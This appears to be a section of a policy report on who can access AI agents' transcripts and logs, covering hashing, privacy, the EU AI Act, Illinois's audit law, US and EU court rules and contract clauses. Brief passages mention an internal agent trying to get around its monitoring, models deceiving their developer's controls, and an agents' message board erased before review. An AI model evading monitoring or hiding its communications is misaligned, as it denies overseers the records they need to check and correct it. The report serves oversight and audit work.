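Storage is probably the smallest cost of logging. If each refund takes 20 entries of one kilobyte, 4,000 refunds a month produce 80 megabytes. Even 1,300 transcripts of two million tokens each, roughly the scale of the Hugging Face investigation, would take only about 10 gigabytes as plain text. Screenshots and database snapshots need far more space, which is another reason to save them selectively.

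Privacy is a much harder problem to solve. An agent's log can contain customers' messages, addresses and payment details, and a correlation identifier can link one person's activity across many companies. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that complete records may conflict with data-protection rules that require companies to keep as little personal data as possible, but don't offer a worked-out solution. The log may also contain trade secrets, such as the shop's rules for detecting fraud.

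A log like this is valuable to a thief, so it needs protection. Kasselman and colleagues recommend recording an identifier or hash of an access token (a digital pass that lets an agent use a service) instead of the token itself, so that someone who steals the log can't use it to get into other systems. If a second party also writes a log, that copy needs protection too, so Zhao advises that the second party keep only the fields needed to decide the claim. To check for double refunds, the payment provider needs the order, amount and time, but not the buyer's complaint.

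A company can also let evaluators read the log in a secure room, on devices that stay there. The evaluators may see the whole log, but readers of their report have to trust their description of it. This arrangement can also make it harder to compare the log with outside records. For example, if a shop doesn't let an evaluator bring in a buyer's bank statement, the evaluator may miss a second payment even if the transcript is perfectly preserved.

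Redacting individual fields lets more people see the record. Replacing each name and card number with a consistent code works better than blanking them out, because the evaluator can still see that two payments went to the same card. However, someone who knows that a friend got an $80 refund on a certain day may work out which code is the friend's. The codes also hide anything that depends on the real value, such as whether the card belonged to the buyer or to an employee.

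A third option is to disclose hashes first and the content later. Kühlewind and Birkholz want their record formats to let a company register a hash of a conversation while keeping the text private. If a dispute arises, the company produces the text and an auditor checks that it matches the hash. Hashing each field separately would let the company reveal the amount of a purchase without revealing the buyer's name.

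Short fields need extra care because anyone can guess them. There are only 100,000 possible refunds up to $1,000, counted in cents, so a computer can hash them all in under a second and see which one matches. The shop can prevent this by adding a long random number to each field before hashing it. It then has to keep those numbers safe, because without them it can't prove what the fields contained.

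Until the company reveals the transcript, an evaluator can learn almost nothing from the hash about what the agent did. The evaluator can then use the hash to detect alterations, but can't use it to recover a transcript that the company has deleted or refuses to produce.

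## Which laws and contracts give outsiders a right to the records?

Neither the European Union nor the United States gives researchers or journalists a general right to read AI agents' transcripts. Regulators can demand some of them, and people with a legal claim can ask a court to order disclosure. Illinois will require yearly audits of the largest developers from 2028. Customers' access depends mostly on their contracts.

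### Six months of logs

The EU's AI Act requires logs only for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or control the safety of a lift. The kettle shop's refund agent almost certainly isn't high-risk, so the Act doesn't require the shop to log anything.

The European Commission's *Article 12*, part of its online guide to the Act, gives the main rule, which is that a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, including events that help identify risks and monitor how the system works. The article lists required fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, where the log must include the times of each use and the database searched. A company with a recruitment agent has much more freedom to decide what to record. Zhao points out that Article 12 doesn't say which records would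 settle a given claim, so a company could comply and still have a log that can't show why its agent rejected an applicant.

Article 19 of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers of high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The appliedAI Institute's *Record Keeping* explains that Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for organisations that use these systems. Six months may be too short to reveal a pattern of unfair rejections.

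None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's "Digital Omnibus", *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems on the market before the relevant date have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company that launches a recruitment agent in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design may therefore never have to keep these logs.

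### Who may read them?

National authorities can request a high-risk system's logs from its provider under Article 21 of the Act. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality agencies, can get information through the authority that supervises the system. The Omnibus lets that authority request the information from the company if necessary.

Other people have much weaker rights. Someone affected by certain high-risk decisions can demand an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act, but cannot demand the log. EU data-protection law entitles people to a copy of their own personal data, so a buyer in France might obtain the entries about her refund, but not those about the other 3,999 refunds that month. The AI Act gives researchers no right comparable to the one in the Digital Services Act, which lets approved researchers request data from very large online platforms.

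The Omnibus gave the strongest inspection powers to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act. The office now supervises most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, which would include an OpenAI agent running on an OpenAI model. The office can enter a provider's premises in the EU, copy data and records, question staff, and order the provider to explain its systems. It can also appoint outside experts and auditors to help.

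The AI Office can also order a company to retain data. An early order could have stopped OpenAI from erasing the agents' message board on 6 July, if the office had known about the board and had grounds to act under the Act. A company that refuses to comply with an inspection or a formal demand for information risks penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

The AI Office may use what it collects only for the purposes of the Act, so it can't pass transcripts to a journalist or to someone suing the company. It publishes the main content of its decisions, but not the evidence behind them. It can also use its powers only to enforce existing obligations, and those for high-risk systems haven't taken effect.

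The European Commission has separate powers over general-purpose models, such as those behind most agents. Article 91 lets it demand the documentation that the Act requires and any other information it needs to assess compliance. *Article 92* lets it evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if that information isn't enough or if it is investigating a systemic risk.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access for an evaluation may include the model's weights, its source code, the infrastructure that hosts it and "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". The developer can't choose the evaluators' questions, and the Commission can make it switch off any logging that would reveal what they are testing. On paper, this is deeper access than any evaluator has obtained by agreement.

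Neither article mentions agents' transcripts. Access to the model wouldn't show what agents did in an earlier incident, so the Commission would probably have to request the transcripts under Article 91. It could request them only if the transcripts were necessary to assess whether the developer had complied with the Act.

The rules on independence may also make it harder to appoint experienced evaluators. The Commission has to consider an expert's contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months, as well as shared staff or resources. METR and Apollo Research have both worked inside AI companies during that time. This doesn't disqualify them, but a developer could object to their appointment. The condition is sensible, but applying it strictly would exclude many of the people who know how to do the work.

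Developers can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply. Signatories agree to have independent evaluators test any model that poses systemic risks, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they look for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. They also agree to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable versions of these models after release, with the chain of thought where it is available. Evaluators can therefore produce transcripts of their own tests, but the code gives them no right to records of the developer's or customers' agents.

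### What will auditors in Illinois see?

In July 2026, Illinois became the third American state, after California and New York, to pass a comprehensive safety law for the most advanced AI models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). All three laws require large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and control catastrophic risks, and to report serious incidents to the state.

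The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires an annual independent audit, starting in 2028. The requirement covers developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's rules on the developer's framework and public reports.

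The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for this, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The Act neither names nor excludes transcripts, so the auditor's access will depend on what the developer promises in its framework. Suppose a developer states there that staff review every case in which an internal agent tries to get around its monitoring. An auditor could reasonably argue that checking this requires a sample of transcripts and the log of staff reviews. If the developer states only that it "takes appropriate steps" to monitor agents, it could argue that its policies and a few interviews are enough.

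The law requires developers' frameworks to cover risks from internal use, including the risk that models circumvent oversight. But developers write these frameworks themselves, and they have a reason to keep their commitments vague, because vague commitments are easier to meet.

The developer also hires the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether this rule would exclude a firm like Accenture, which has a commercial partnership with Anthropic. To protect its secrets, the developer may make the auditor work on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying.

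The public gets a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of the developer receiving it. The report must describe the auditor's methods and the kind of information reviewed, so readers should be able to tell whether the auditor saw transcripts. The developer has to describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can, which is better than the terms of METR's spring pilot. Any of the auditor's working papers that reach the state are exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

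The biggest gap is that the Act sets no minimum period for keeping agents' transcripts, although it does set one for the audit report and any passages developers redact. An auditor who arrives in December may find that the developer has already deleted the transcripts from March.

Incident reports won't fill this gap. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, but the report only has to include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, and "a short and plain statement". It isn't clear that the attack on Hugging Face would have qualified, because nobody was hurt and the category for deceptive models covers only deception that is aimed at the developer's controls and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

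A developer that skips its audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the state's attorney general can enforce this, so a customer or researcher can't use the Act to sue for records. A million dollars is a small sum for companies of this size, but they may care more about the embarrassment of a public lawsuit.

California and New York had no equivalent audit requirement when Illinois passed its law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, therefore lets outsiders read published policies and summaries but doesn't require an auditor to compare them with the records.

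Two California bills deal mainly with who carries out audits. SB 813 concerns private organisations that the state would approve to verify AI models, and AB 1405 concerns a public register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct. Both bills have changed since lawmakers introduced them in 2025, so their current texts need checking. Registration can help a company find a qualified auditor, but a registered auditor still needs a contract or another law to access transcripts.

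The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so it doesn't give evaluators a right to the signatories' records. A company that falsely claimed in public to have had an independent audit could still face legal action under ordinary laws against deceiving customers.

| Rule | Who can inspect | Can they see agents' transcripts? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, logging duties | National authorities, from December 2027 at the earliest | Yes, if the log contains them |
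| AI Act, powers of the AI Office | The AI Office and experts it appoints | Yes, when enforcing the Act |
| AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | The Commission and experts it appoints | Probably, if needed to assess compliance |
| EU code of practice | Evaluators working with signatories | Those of their own tests |
| Illinois SB 315 | An auditor hired by the developer, from 2028 | Possibly, if "reasonably necessary" |
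| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Approved verifiers and registered auditors | Approval or registration alone isn't enough |
| New York RAISE Act | No outside auditor required | No |
| White House accord | An auditor or evaluator working with the company | Only if the company agrees |

### Half a transcript in court

Courts can force a company to produce records even if no regulator has asked for them. In a US federal lawsuit, each side can request relevant documents from the other and subpoena records from third parties. The kettle shop could sue the vendor of its refund agent, request the agent's transcripts, and subpoena the payment provider's log.

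Under Federal Rule of Evidence 106, if one side introduces part of a statement, the other can require it to introduce any other part that "in fairness ought to be considered at the same time". Suppose the vendor shows the jury the timeout at step 6 and argues that any sensible agent would have tried again. The shop could insist that the jury also see the agent's reasoning before step 7, where it recognised that the payment might have gone through and decided not to use a step to check.

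Rule 106 helps only a party that already knows what the missing part contains. The rule applies to "statements", which the rules of evidence generally treat as something a person asserts, so lawyers may argue about whether it covers machine-written text. A judge who thinks it doesn't could probably still let the jury see the missing part alongside the part the other side introduced, because judges have broad control over how the parties present evidence.

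Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) covers electronic records that a party should have kept for a lawsuit but lost because it didn't take reasonable steps to preserve them. If the records can't be restored or replaced and the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures to repair that harm. The judge can tell the jury to presume that the lost records were unfavourable only if the party meant to deprive the other side of them.

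The EU's new Product Liability Directive is more favourable to the injured person. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Each member state must write the directive into its own law. Under Article 9, a person who presents enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets. If the defendant doesn't comply, Article 10 requires the court to presume the product was defective, though the defendant can try to prove otherwise.

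The directive wouldn't help the kettle shop. It lets individuals claim compensation for injuries, property damage and the loss of private data, but it doesn't cover companies' losses or purely financial ones.

### The boiler and the missing log

Suppose a family buys an AI agent, launched in mid-December 2026, to control the heating in their house. In January, while they are away, the boiler shuts off for two nights, the pipes burst, and the water causes $120,000 of damage. The thermostat's history shows when the boiler shut off, but not whether the agent or someone with the app gave the order. On 1 February the family's lawyer writes to the agent's provider to claim compensation and ask for the log. The provider deletes logs after 30 days, and nobody suspends the deletion, so the log is deleted two weeks later.

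In a US federal court, the company's duty to preserve the log began no later than the day it received the letter. The judge would first ask whether another copy exists, perhaps with the company that supplies the model. If one does, the family can use it, and Rule 37(e) provides no remedy for the loss. If not, the judge could let the family tell the jury about the deletion. But forgetting to suspend automatic deletion is normally carelessness, so the judge wouldn't presume that the log was unfavourable to the company. That would probably change if a manager had written "let it expire before they get it" in an email.

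Now suppose the family lives in the EU and the company still has the log but refuses to hand it over. The family shows the court the thermostat's history and a plumber's report, and the court orders disclosure under Article 9. If the company still refuses, the court has to presume that the agent was defective, and the family doesn't need to prove that the company was hiding anything. The court would also presume that the defect caused the damage if such defects typically cause this kind of damage. The company could rebut both presumptions, most easily by producing a log that clears the agent.

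If the EU company had deleted the log, the outcome would be less certain. Article 9 covers evidence "at its disposal", so the company could argue that it had nothing left to disclose. The directive doesn't specify what should happen then, so national courts will have to decide. The family could still rely on Article 10, which also lets a court presume a defect if technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove and a defect is likely. But if courts accepted the company's argument, they would treat a company that deleted its logs early better than one that kept them and refused to share them. A minimum retention period would remove much of the incentive to delete logs early, but the AI Act sets one only for high-risk systems.

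Neither presumption is evidence of what the agent did. In Zhao's terms, the claim that the agent switched off the boiler remains undecidable without the log, even if the court orders the company to pay. An evaluator who cites the judgment as evidence about the agent's behaviour should check whether the court reached it by examining records or by presuming a defect.

### What should a customer's contract say?

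Some laws require companies to agree on access in advance. If a vendor processes personal data for an EU customer, their contract must let the customer, or an auditor the customer chooses, check that the vendor follows data-protection rules. EU banks must have broader audit rights over technology suppliers that support their critical functions. The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its models or tools to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Under the Omnibus, national authorities can now fine them if they don't.

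A general right to "audit the vendor's controls" often produces only policies and certificates. Zhao's conditions for a checkable claim are a good basis for something more useful. Following them, the kettle shop's clause might read:

"For every refund the agent attempts, the vendor will keep the prompts, tool calls with their arguments, exact replies, model version and refund policy version for two years. Both parties will accept the payment provider's log as proof of whether money moved. Within ten working days of a request, the vendor will give the shop, or an auditor bound by confidentiality, a list of all runs and the full transcripts of any runs they select. The vendor will mark every redaction and suspend deletion as soon as the shop reports an incident. If the vendor can't produce a transcript, it will repay any duplicate refund that the payment log shows for that run."

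The last sentence gives the vendor a financial reason to keep good records. It works like the presumption in the Product Liability Directive, but the shop doesn't have to go to court to establish what a missing transcript means.

The vendor can promise only records it can get. If its model provider stores nothing and supplies only summaries of the chain of thought, the vendor can't hand over the raw reasoning. Before signing, the shop should therefore ask which records each supplier keeps. It may also want the vendor to keep the same model version available for a few months so an investigator can rerun a failure.

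A small shop will often have to accept the vendor's standard terms. Large customers have more bargaining power, and governments have the most. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments make audits a condition of buying advanced AI, especially for health and defence. If a vendor has to build a tool to export complete transcripts for a government, it can offer the same tool to smaller customers at little extra cost.

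Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually give outside evaluators access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. Publishing those terms would let readers check what an evaluator could have examined and give the next evaluator a starting point for negotiation.

### Protection for people who test without permission

Researchers who test an agent without a contract risk losing their accounts, because developers' terms of use often forbid the prompts these tests need. They may also fear a lawsuit, particularly under laws against unauthorised access to computers. A safe harbour is a promise or a law that protects researchers who follow certain rules.

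Many speakers at an October 2024 workshop wanted both legal and technical protection for outside evaluators, according to the technology policy blog Freedom to Tinker. Technical protection would keep developers from suspending researchers' accounts for good-faith tests. One speaker, Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, said it wasn't clear whom to tell about a flaw in a model that many other companies' products use. Software security has had procedures for reporting flaws for years.

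Brundage and colleagues propose targeted safe harbours that apply only to people who follow established good practice and that don't leave victims without compensation. These limits address the risk that criminals could claim to be researchers, or that careless testers could cause damage and escape liability.

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against the outside evaluators to whom they give access after a model's release. The evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. This is a useful model for other countries, but it covers only the companies that signed and doesn't protect every researcher who opens an account.

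A safe harbour also protects only the testing. Researchers could use it to send a refund agent hundreds of invented requests and publish how often it paid twice, but they would still have no right to see the transcripts of its real refunds.
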